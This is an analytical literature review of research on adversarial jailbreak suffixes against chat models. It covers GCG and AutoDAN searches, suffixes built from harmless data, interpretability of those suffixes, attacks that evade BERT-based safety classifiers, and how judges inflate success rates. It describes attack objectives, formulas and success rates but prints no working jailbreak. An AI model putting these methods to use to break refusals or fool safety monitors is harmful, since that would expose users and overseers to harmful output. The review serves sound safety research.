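*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart that draws similar replies, and that these counterparts transfer between models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can extract specific information from such strings. The researchers took short passages about invented entities, so that no model could answer from memory, and searched for garbled versions from which two small models could reconstruct the originals. Given only the garbled versions, five other models answered an average of 80% of questions about the passages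 correctly, compared with 98% when given the originals. On easy arithmetic problems, they got 54% right from garbled text and 88% from the originals.

The most informative comparison is with a simpler scramble, in which the researchers shuffled the words of a passage and inserted special characters. With this scramble, the same five models got 54% right on the passages and 27% on the arithmetic, so the search had added something beyond the original words. But the garbled strings kept many of those words, and the method worked much worse when the researchers excluded them. When they deleted tokens one at a time, the original words usually affected the model most. These results are good evidence that models can understand text despite noise, but weaker evidence that the noise itself has meaning.

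Duan and colleagues also ran a language-model version of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed images. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. On one set of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 after this training, compared with 0.760 after training on readable instructions and 0.627 when random tokens replaced the instructions. The garbled instructions therefore carried information that a model could learn from. However, the search that produced these instructions explicitly rewarded strings for preserving meaning, whereas GCG rewards strings only for making the affirmative target more likely. The experiment therefore leaves open whether jailbreak suffixes also carry meaning.

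Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied prompts from a search more like GCG's, which looked for any ten tokens that made a model produce a given continuation. In 73% of cases, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. They could replace some of the remaining tokens with many unrelated ones, but others only with closely related ones, such as "Tehran" with "Iran". The last token mattered most and often led naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occurred in the model's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first was typically about as common as pairs in natural text.

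On this evidence, optimized prompts are a mixture of keywords, filler and leftovers rather than a hidden language. But none of these prompts was a jailbreak, and the finding about the last token may not apply to jailbreak suffixes, because chat template tokens separate the suffix from the reply.

Researchers also disagree about whether models process gibberish in a special way. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared hand-written and machine-generated prompts and concluded that models had developed a distinct pathway for the latter. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, probes could tell optimized prompts from natural ones using only a few activations. But setting those activations to zero disrupted the processing of natural prompts about as much as that of optimized ones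 in most layers, so the activations are not a separate pathway for gibberish.

### Rare tokens and unseen pairs

If suffixes carry features from ordinary data, it matters how much of a suffix occurs in that data. Melamed and colleagues checked this for two models with known training data and found that optimized prompts used rarer tokens than natural prompts did. They suggest that rare tokens may give the search a stronger signal because the model has had little training on them. If so, these tokens would be more like bugs than features learned from the data.

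In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens in jailbreaks occurred in a trillion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus that includes web pages, books, Reddit posts and code. Effective attacks relied on pairs that were absent from the corpus, or on rare ones typical of sources such as Reddit or code. The share of absent pairs depended on the model. For one attack, which combines a suffix found by random search with a hand-written template, it was 53.4% against Llama-2-7B but only 3.6% against Llama-3.1-8B.

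A model cannot have learned a pair of tokens as a unit if it never saw the pair, but it may still have learned something about each token. Dolma is also only a stand-in for Llama's training data. To find out whether the attacks needed unusual pairs, Boreiko and colleagues reran them with only text that passed a filter lenient enough to admit 99.9% of real text. The random-search attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B and from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. GCG's fell from 36% to 24% on Llama-2-7B. Unusual pairs made Llama-2 easier to attack, but most successful attacks did not need them.

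### Jailbreaks made from harmless data

The most direct test of the view comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, a study that first appeared in 2024. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had a model rewrite the replies in a uniform format, either as poems or as numbered points. After filtering out anything harmful, they searched for one suffix that would produce these replies when added to any of the prompts. The search minimized the average loss over all N pairs of prompt and reply:

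L(suffix) = −(1/N) Σ log p(replyᵢ | promptᵢ + suffix).

This resembles GCG's loss but includes no harmful request or affirmative target, so any effect on refusal is a by-product of learning a format.

The researchers made each suffix in two forms. A token suffix is text a user could type. An embedding suffix is a list of vectors fed directly into the model in place of token vectors, so the search can adjust it gradually and is not restricted to real tokens. They tested each suffix on 500 new harmless prompts to see whether it produced the format, and on 520 harmful requests to see whether it broke safety training. GPT-4 judged the results of both tests.

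| Suffix | Llama-2-7B: format produced | Llama-2-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: format produced | Mistral-7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Numbered points, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem, embeddings | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Numbered points, embeddings | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The first prediction holds, since a suffix built only from harmless data broke Llama-2's safety training on about two-thirds of harmful requests. Mistral-7B had weaker safety training, and every suffix worked on it. The embedding suffixes followed the same pattern on two more models. On Llama-3-8B, the poem suffix succeeded 5.4% of the time and the numbered-points suffix 93.6%, while both worked on Vicuna.

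The poem suffix controlled the format of harmless replies as well as the other token suffix did, yet it never jailbroke Llama-2. Strong control over the style of a reply is evidently not enough, so something about numbered points in particular must matter. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A reply in numbered points begins with "1." and a first step where the model would normally write "I cannot", which may be why the format matters. If so, the numbered-points suffix works only because it dictates a suitable opening, as GCG's affirmative target does.

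A plain request for a numbered list would be a useful comparison for these suffixes. Llama-2 presumably still refuses most harmful requests that include such an instruction. If so, the suffix must carry something besides the format, or carry the format far more strongly than a plain instruction does.

### Whether the suffix or the prompt dominates

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference between the two formats by the strength of the features. To measure strength, they use the model's last hidden state, which is the vector at the final token from which the model computes the first word of its reply. They record it for the prompt alone, for the suffix alone, and for the two together. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the combined vector and each of the others, treating each position in the vectors as a data point:

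corr(x, y) = cov(x, y) / (σₓ σᵧ),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two vectors rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Suppose the prompt alone gives (1, 2, 3, 4), the suffix alone gives (2, 4, 1, 3), and the two together give (1, 3, 2, 4). The combined vector has a correlation of 0.8 with the prompt's and 0.6 with the suffix's, so by this measure the prompt has more influence.

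With a row of 20 exclamation marks as the suffix, the correlations in Llama-2 were 0.99 with the prompt and 0.01 with the suffix. With GCG suffixes, they were 0.57 and 0.73. The embedding suffix for poems gave a higher correlation with the prompt (0.95) than with the suffix (0.54), while the one for numbered points gave a lower correlation with the prompt (0.47) than with the suffix (0.78). This pattern agrees with the success rates and resembles attention hijacking.

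As an explanation, however, this is close to circular, because two prompts tend to have similar last hidden states whenever the model is about to open its reply in the same way. The model refuses the harmful request with or without the poem suffix, so we would expect the combined prompt to correlate highly with the request alone. With the other suffix, the model is about to write "1." whether or not there is a request, so we would expect a high correlation with the suffix alone. The correlations may therefore only reflect whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Showing that the suffix's feature causes compliance would require removing the feature from the hidden state and checking whether refusals return.

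### Looking for features in jailbreak suffixes

To test the second prediction, Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then added the resulting suffixes to harmless prompts and looked for distinctive features in the replies. One embedding suffix made the model answer in the style of a program in BASIC, an old programming language, and another made it repeat itself. Each effect appeared in 54–63% of replies to harmless prompts, and each suffix succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. A token suffix from the same search produced bullet points in 78.6% of replies to harmless prompts. The researchers suspect the search favours this format because many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions.

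Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their suffixes had no observable feature, and say that such a suffix may have no feature or may have one they failed to recognize. The second possibility makes the claim hard to refute, because no suffix could count against it. They also found their examples by looking through replies for distinctive styles, and a long search through odd outputs will usually find a few that people can name.

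Even a recognizable feature may not be what breaks safety training. One embedding suffix jailbroke Llama-2 on 93.5% of harmful requests but produced its storytelling style in only 28.6% of harmless replies. If the style caused the jailbreaks, we would expect it to appear more reliably. The poem suffix reliably produced its style but caused no jailbreaks.

The most striking success rates also come from embedding suffixes, which are not real text. In ordinary training, a model receives only the vectors of actual tokens, so a suffix made of other vectors may push it into states that no text could produce. Embedding suffixes show what can override refusal inside the model, but token suffixes are better evidence about jailbreak prompts.

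In a further experiment, the researchers attacked models without a suffix. They fine-tuned several models, including some from OpenAI, on harmless data in uniform formats and then gave them ordinary harmful requests. Training on numbered points severely weakened refusals, while training on poems weakened them far less. The suffix search had shown the same contrast between formats, so the contrast is not merely a quirk of that method. This is some of the best evidence for the view because it points to a weakness that exists independently of any suffix. However, it does not separate the two explanations, because a model that has learned to open every reply with "1." has also unlearned its usual way of starting a refusal.

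### Reading named concepts before the reply begins

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for features inside the model, using a list of concepts fixed in advance, rather than relying on what people happen to notice in its replies. They defined 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and described each pair in a sentence or two. Language models wrote 1,000 matched stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. The vector for a concept is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of stories, the same way the refusal direction is computed, and it is named after the pair. In tests, the vectors could be used to identify examples of their concepts in real conversations and web text, and adding a vector to the model's activations usually moved its replies towards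 the concept.

The researchers ran a faster version of GCG against three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the last token before the reply, with and without the suffixes, and ranked the concepts by how far the suffixes moved the average. Many of the largest shifts were away from safe behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, these included shifts from rejecting harmful requests written in cipher to fulfilling them, and from refusing to help with biological weapons to helping. The model had not yet begun its reply, so harmful text in that reply cannot have caused these shifts, but the decision to comply, which forms at the same token, could have.

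The labels should not be taken literally. GCG suffixes are not ciphers, and adding one to a general mixture of harmful requests does not turn them into requests about biological weapons. The vectors also overlap heavily. In Qwen3-8B, six directions account for 64% of the variation among all 1,036 vectors, so a shift along one direction that separates refusing from complying would appear in the ranking many times under different names. Scherbakov and colleagues similarly warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Some of the highest-ranked shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, such as those from inclusive to exclusive design and from guilt to innocence, are also hard to connect with jailbreaks.

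The study measured the shifts only by comparing prompts with a suffix to the same prompts without one. It did not test random strings or failed suffixes, so some of the movement could be a reaction to any odd text. The results for Gemma-2-9B suggest this is a real concern. Its largest shift in cosine similarity was about the same as Llama's (0.153 and 0.152), but the attack succeeded on only 9.8% of requests to Gemma, compared with 38.1% to Llama. Cosine similarities are not strictly comparable between models, but a shift that causes compliance should match the success rate more closely than this.

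To try to reverse the effect, the researchers took the five concepts that had shifted most at one late layer and pushed the activation at the last token back towards the safe side. They scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. They did include a control here, repeating the experiment with random directions of the same strength.

| Model | Suffix alone | Pushed towards safe concepts | Pushed in random directions |
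|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen and Llama, the named directions clearly reduced harmful replies more than random ones did, so they have some causal connection with those replies. The effect on Gemma was negligible, though its replies contained little harm to begin with. Random directions also lowered Qwen's score considerably, so part of its improvement came from disturbing the model in any direction. The same push caused almost no refusals on harmless prompts (at most 0.6%), whereas adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests in experiments by Arditi and colleagues. The named directions may therefore carry more than a signal to refuse, or a push at a single token may be too weak to start a refusal on its own.

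If suffixes exploit a feature the model has learned, separate searches should arrive at the same one. The evidence above does not show this, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reports such a convergence in four safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or harmful. Independent GCG attacks on them relied on the same small, interpretable set of neurons. The attack's signal formed at the suffix tokens in early layers, and attention then carried it to the rest of the text. This suggests that suffixes can add content of their own as well as draw attention away from the request. But the classifiers belong to the BERT family, in which attention runs in both directions, so a suffix can change how the model represents the request itself. A suffix cannot do this in a chat model. The classifiers also have no refusal behavior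 for a suffix to override.

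## The view that readable adversarial prompts explain more than gibberish

Some researchers think that readable suffixes reveal more than gibberish about what is wrong with safety training. A suffix that moves a harmful request into a novel suggests that the training covered too little fiction, but a string of punctuation and code fragments doesn't point to any particular gap. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) call fluent inputs "more revealing of underlying mechanisms" in *ContextBench*, a set of tests for methods that rewrite text to trigger chosen behaviours, but they assume this and do not test it.

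A readable adversarial prompt explains more than gibberish only if the model complies because of what the text means to a reader. If it does, a paraphrase should work about as well as the original, and equally fluent text on a neutral topic should fail.

### Triggers that matched flaws in the data

The best precedent, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), predates chat models. It used a gradient-guided search to find short sequences of words that made a model give a chosen wrong answer on almost any input. Some of the targets were models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions.

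It would be easy to explain this by the meaning of "nobody", but Wallace and colleagues checked the data instead. Earlier work had found that some words in SNLI's second sentences tend to go with particular labels. The researchers ranked all the words by their pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

Suppose a word appears in 1% of second sentences, and a third of all pairs are contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, about 0.33% of pairs would be contradictions containing the word. If the real figure is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.0. The trigger words ranked high by PMI for the labels they produced, and "nobody" ranked first.

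The researchers then skipped the search and used the words with the highest PMI for contradiction as triggers. One model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Nobody would guess from the meaning of "tv" that it signals a contradiction. The triggers were diagnostic because they matched a measurable bias in the data, and their readability contributed little.

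The same check gave more mixed results for SQuAD, a dataset in which models answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Each trigger consisted of a false answer surrounded by other words. In the trigger for "why" questions, those words included "because", the word most strongly associated with real answers to such questions. But some triggers contained words that never appeared shortly before a real answer of that type, and triggers built from strongly associated words did little better than the false answer alone.

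Wallace and colleagues therefore tested another explanation, that the models select any phrase of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question. When they cut each question down to its question word, the triggers' success rate rose from 32–48% to 96–100%. A model given only "who?" can use only the type, so this doesn't prove that it makes no use of the rest of a full question. But the triggers also worked 41–49% of the time on full questions when the researchers replaced the false answer with another of the same type, which fits the explanation.

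Wallace and colleagues also found triggers for GPT-2, but these were nonsensical and the researchers did not trace them to the training data. They suggested that future work look for grammatical triggers, which would be easier to interpret.

### Jailbreaks that people can read

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, produced readable jailbreaks with a search that writes a suffix from left to right, as a language model writes a reply. It scores each candidate for the next token x by

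score(x) = w · log p(target | text so far + x) + log p(x | text so far).

The first term is GCG's objective of making an affirmative opening likely. The second rewards tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that point, and w sets the balance between the two. Where many words could naturally come next, the second term is similar for all of them, so the first determines which is chosen. After "once upon a", almost the only natural word is "time", so the choice depends on the second term.

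This formula does not refer to any strategy, yet some of the suffixes for Vicuna-7B resembled jailbreaks that people write by hand. Some moved the request into a fictional world, a foreign language or computer code. Others added detailed instructions about the format of the reply. Zhu and colleagues connect these to two existing explanations of hand-written jailbreaks: safety training does not extend to unfamiliar settings, and the pressure to follow detailed instructions can outweigh the training to refuse. If a search that starts from nothing finds the same strategies as people, those strategies are more likely to reflect real weaknesses than the habits of jailbreak writers.

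Fluent suffixes also generalized better when they were optimized on a single request. They succeeded on 77.6% of new requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 44.0% for GCG suffixes. We would expect this if fluent suffixes contained a general strategy. But when both kinds were optimized on 25 requests, GCG suffixes succeeded more often, at 96.4% compared with 88.0%, so gibberish can be just as general.

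Another method from the same year, also called *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), cannot support this argument because it starts from a jailbreak that people wrote by hand. A language model produces variations of that jailbreak, and a genetic algorithm then keeps the most successful ones, swaps sentences between them and rewords them. Any strategy in the final prompt probably came from the original jailbreak, so the search has not rediscovered it.

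Even the version by Zhu and colleagues may depend partly on jailbreaks written by people. The second term of its score reflects the probabilities Vicuna assigns to possible continuations of a message, and the ChatGPT conversations in Vicuna's training data may have included jailbreaks. The evidence for rediscovery also consists of selected examples, with no count of how many suffixes show a recognizable strategy.

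The examples look less strategic when read in full. One sets the request in a futuristic city, and the excerpt in the paper's main text ends soon after. The complete suffix continues with a mock editor's note warning against encouraging illegal activity, then a question about a harmless location such as a park. If the model were responding to the meaning of the whole suffix, the second half should have made it more likely to refuse. A person who reads only the excerpt will see role-play and think it explains the jailbreak.

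### What fluency costs

A fluency constraint cannot improve the best possible attack, because every fluent string is also available to an unconstrained search. It could still help an imperfect search by steering it away from dead ends, but in practice it often seems to make the search harder.

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict:

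perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have a perplexity of 10, the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. Zhu and colleagues' suffixes for Vicuna had a perplexity of about 12, while the median for real user prompts was 126. The suffixes were therefore more predictable than typical user prompts, but that does not necessarily make them natural.

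Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to attack with readable text. The most successful suffixes against it worked on 35.0% of new requests but had an average perplexity of 769. Settings that favoured fluency lowered the perplexity to about 200, but also lowered the success rate to 10–11%. GCG suffixes, with a perplexity of about 338,000, reached only 11.7%, so high perplexity alone does not make an attack strong. These averages come from a few runs with widely varying results.

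The drop in success for fluent suffixes might mean that Llama-2 resists readable text, or only that this search is bad at finding readable text that works. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that genetic methods had found readable prompts with high success rates against Llama-2, which favours the second explanation. A comparison by Boreiko and colleagues on ten models also favours it. Restricting GCG to text that passed their lenient filter lowered its average success rate from 28% to 24%, while three attacks designed to produce fluent text reached only 10–19% under the same filter. However, the filter checks only neighbouring pairs of tokens, so a nonsensical string can pass it.

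Forcing a prompt to be fluent may also change how it works. Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their search for unintelligible counterparts of ordinary prompts. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the effects of the originals less closely. Ben-Tov and colleagues found much less attention hijacking in hand-written jailbreaks than in GCG suffixes, so an explanation of a readable prompt may not apply to gibberish.

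*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) adapted GCG to find fluent prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model, in order to learn what that part responds to. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) directly tested whether fluency makes such prompts easier to interpret, using features inside Gemma 2 2B. Three raters judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. A fluency penalty made no significant difference to their ratings, and in a related experiment stronger penalties hindered the search. Without the penalty, prompts that activated a feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645.

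In that experiment, prompts became clearer when they hit their target, whether or not they read smoothly. Fluency may matter more for jailbreaks. Cardoso and colleagues note that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, whereas their own search targets one feature inside the model. Fluency could help by ruling out some of those mechanisms.

### Whether the readable content causes the effect

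A prompt can also work for a reason that its reader would not think of. In one of Graham and colleagues' tests, the search had to edit a story so that a model would describe a politician's healthcare plan as "rash" instead of "sound". It produced a nonsensical sentence mentioning fever and headache, which evidently made "rash" likely as a medical term. People can work this out because they know the target word. A jailbreak search targets only an affirmative opening, so readers have no such clue.

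*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) takes this worry to its extreme. It proposes that for any task and any text, even text that contradicts the task, there is a prompt made of vectors that works nearly as well as the best one and whose nearest real tokens spell out that text. A search over real tokens has much less freedom than one over vectors, so this is more a warning than evidence about readable jailbreaks.

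The clearest test with neutral text concerns many-shot jailbreaks, which seem to work because the model continues the pattern of compliance in the sample conversations. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful conversations with harmless ones or with meaningless dummy text. On Llama models, these prompts often worked as well as the originals or better, so the harmful conversations were unnecessary. But the researchers kept an instruction that gave the model a malicious role, and this readable text did matter. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompts became very long. Length does not explain every long jailbreak, however. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that text related to the request had more effect than unrelated text.

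Researchers have tested paraphrases less carefully. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes a defence system, a language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms. The originals succeeded 4.9% of the time and the paraphrases 1.4%. The defence caught most of the prompts that failed. Among prompts that passed its input checks, about 71% of the originals succeeded, compared with 20 of 48 paraphrases (about 42%). This suggests that exact wording matters as well as meaning, but the 48 paraphrases are a small and unrepresentative group, and repeated substitution may also have distorted their meaning.

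Other researchers have changed the readable content of prompts. *Say It Differently* (2025) compares harmful requests in neutral wording with versions that express emotions and attitudes. Fear, compassion and curiosity led to more unsafe replies than open hostility. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) identifies prompt features that seem to cause jailbreaks, such as the number of steps in the task, and reports that strengthening them in failed prompts raised the success rate on all the models tested. Both results show that rewriting a prompt can change the outcome, but it is harder to tell which change was responsible. Adding steps to a task, for example, also makes the prompt longer and alters its wording.

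An explanation is more convincing if researchers form it before they find the readable prompt. In the study of safety classifiers described earlier, researchers interpreted neurons involved in gibberish attacks and derived readable examples from those interpretations, which also worked on larger models. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that such classifiers often rely on keywords that happen to occur with certain labels in their training data, much as SNLI models did.

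In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) ran the closest parallel to the SNLI check for chat models. They took 2,134 harmful requests from standard benchmarks and removed phrases that concern only the style of the answer, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the phrase was present. Removing the phrase may leave something that is hardly a request, which could explain some of the difference, but the effect also appeared in a controlled experiment with artificial style phrases. For the OLMo models, the researchers could check the data used to teach the models to follow instructions. Style phrases in successful requests shared more word pairs with that data than those in unsuccessful requests.

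Xiao and colleagues then tested the connection by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for lists or poems. The model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style. Zhao and colleagues had found that training on poems did little damage, but the harmful requests they tested did not ask for poems. The weakness may therefore depend on whether the request matches the style of the training data.

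None of these requests came from a jailbreak search. To apply the same check to fluent suffixes, researchers would need to test whether the suffixes' phrases are unusually common in a model's instruction data, and whether common phrases taken straight from that data also weaken refusals. The word "tv" similarly fooled the SNLI models without any search.

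## The view that suffixes are artefacts of one model and one search method

A sceptic would reject the assumption behind all three accounts so far, that a suffix reflects something lasting about safety training. On this view, a suffix is only what one search happened to find in one model. Another run or another model would have produced a different string, and researchers would have explained it differently.

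### An affirmative opening is only a proxy

GCG maximizes the probability of an affirmative opening as a proxy for a harmful answer, but a model can produce one without the other. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model used in most of the work by Ben-Tov and colleagues. The request was for a tutorial on hacking a government database. With a GCG suffix attached, the model began "Sure, here's a tutorial" and restated the request, which met the search's objective, but it then refused and warned of serious consequences.

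*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a similar failure with a different objective. The search was for a prompt that would make a list of stock refusals unlikely, but Llama-2 still refused, in mock-Shakespearean English that contained none of the listed phrases.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by running 800 GCG attacks on Gemma-2 and three generations of Llama and labelling the replies by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 usually began as the search intended and then gave an incomplete or useless answer. When the search reached a lower loss, outright refusals became rarer but incomplete or useless answers became more common, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. To rule out a weak search as the cause, the researchers supplied the opening themselves,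 which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and most attacks still failed.

A low loss does not reliably predict even how the response will open. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that some suffixes failed despite a low loss because the first token of the target was still unlikely. Suppose the target has 20 tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.99, for a total loss of 1.80. Another gives every token a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of 2.11. GCG would select the first suffix, although the model would probably open with a refusal. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Vicuna-13B, where a high loss usually meant failure but a low loss did not distinguish successes from failures.

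This objection has limits. Most of the suffixes made by Ben-Tov and colleagues worked better than random suffixes even when the affirmative opening was already supplied, so they must do more than secure that opening. How good a proxy the opening is for compliance also depends on the model. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) reports that current models vary enormously in how readily they comply once the start of their reply is supplied.

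When Zhu and colleagues replaced the response opening that GCG usually targets with openings suited to each model, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from about 15% to at least 70%. They infer that safety training covers familiar openings and does not generalize well to others. This inference about safety training comes from varying the target, not from reading the suffixes.

### Fragile strings

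If a suffix worked through some general weakness, we might expect small changes to it to make little difference. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) tested this on 20-token gibberish prompts, optimized with GCG to make the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna write an exact text, such as a news headline or a toxic sentence. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97%. But reproducing an exact text is a stricter test than answering a harmful request, so jailbreak suffixes may be less fragile than these prompts.

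The search was also no worse at producing toxic text than harmless text. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded for 55% of the toxic sentences and 20–40% of the texts in the three harmless sets. A sceptic could conclude that GCG exploits a general way of steering models that has little to do with safety training. Cherepanova and Zou suggest instead that safety training does not cover such unusual inputs. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the prompts contained no harmful request for the model to refuse.

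The gibberish was not entirely arbitrary, though. Prompts for Wikipedia text often contained "wiki", even though the target never did. The researchers also measured conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token given the one before it. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the gibberish and 12.06 for natural prompts. By this measure, the gibberish was about a fifth of the way from random to natural.

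Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *SmoothLLM*, that actual jailbreaks were fragile. Some ways of altering 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes cut their success rate on Vicuna and Llama-2 to below 1%. The researchers used this to build a defence that randomly alters several copies of each prompt, runs the model on all of them and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. Their mathematical guarantee for the defence assumed that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed.

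Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success fades gradually instead. For suffixes against Llama-2 with k randomly chosen characters replaced, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives about 31% with no changes, 21% after one change, 6% after five, and never less than 1.3%. Some tokens may not matter. *Mask-GCG* (2025) cut one suffix from 30 tokens to 18 and it still worked, although the typical reduction was much smaller.

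The fragility of suffixes is weak evidence that they are artefacts of one model and one search method. A search that accepts any string that works does not select for strings that tolerate changes, so we would expect fragile suffixes whatever the mechanism. A suffix can also be sensitive to changes in its wording and still work on hundreds of different requests, as the most universal ones did on Gemma 2.

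### Many solutions to one search

The number of working suffixes is a more serious problem. GCG normally returns only the suffix with the lowest loss, but Liao and Sun tested every candidate the search tried for each of 30 harmful requests. For each request they jailbroke, they found on average about 12,300 different working suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 46,200 on Vicuna-7B. Many of these must be near-copies, since the candidates at each step differ from the current suffix by a single token.

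Individual suffixes can be fragile even when many suffixes work. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 variants that differ from it by one token. If three-quarters of them failed, 160,000 would still work.

This makes it risky to interpret any one suffix. Suppose a researcher finds a fragment of code in a working suffix and concludes that the model complied because it treated the request as a programming task. Thousands of other suffixes would have worked, and many may contain no code. The researcher would need to compare how often code appears in working and failed suffixes. If it appears in 30% of both, it doesn't explain why the working ones succeed.

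The same problem affects success rates. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) found that universal suffixes from repeated runs of the same method varied so much in success rate that it reports the best, average and worst of ten runs. This variation casts doubt on conclusions drawn from single suffixes, including those of Arditi and colleagues and of Cakar and colleagues.

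The natural remedy is to study many suffixes together. *SALSA* (2026) treats successful suffixes as samples from a single distribution and pools suffixes optimized on several models to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. However, the common distribution is a hypothesis, and the models do not contribute equally to the pool. The 1,200 suffixes of Ben-Tov and colleagues answer the objection better because they include failures. A property that correlates with universality across so many suffixes is unlikely to be an accident of one of them, but it could still be peculiar to the way GCG searches.

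One such peculiarity is that the string comes after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five 7-billion-parameter models and placed the optimized string either before or after the request. Neither position was consistently better. On Llama-2, strings succeeded 35% of the time at the front and 40% at the end, while on Qwen2.5 the rates were 60% and 45%. But when strings at the front succeeded, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the string.

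Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention weights from the opening words of the reply, not contributions to the chat template tokens, so their result is not a direct test of attention hijacking. It still suggests that hijacking is only one route to a jailbreak. A plausible reason for the difference is that a string before the request, unlike a suffix, can change how the model represents the request itself. If so, the evidence for hijacking partly reflects the researchers' decision to put the string last.

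### How judges inflate success

Researchers may also have overestimated how often suffixes work. Whether Gemma 2's reply about hacking a database counts as a success depends on the judge. A judge that looks for refusal phrases only in the opening words would count it as a success. One that searches the whole reply might detect the refusal, depending on its list of phrases. The list in *Baseline Defenses* would work because it includes the word "illegal", which appears in the reply. A judge that scores the content should count the attack as a failure, since the reply contains no instructions.

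*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of judge on the same attacks. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, GCG's success rate was 93.3% when measured with a list of refusal phrases and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the content. On the smallest Llama-3.2 model, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. Phrase lists remain popular because they are free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used one as its primary measure for about 215,000 replies, with a language model as a second judge.

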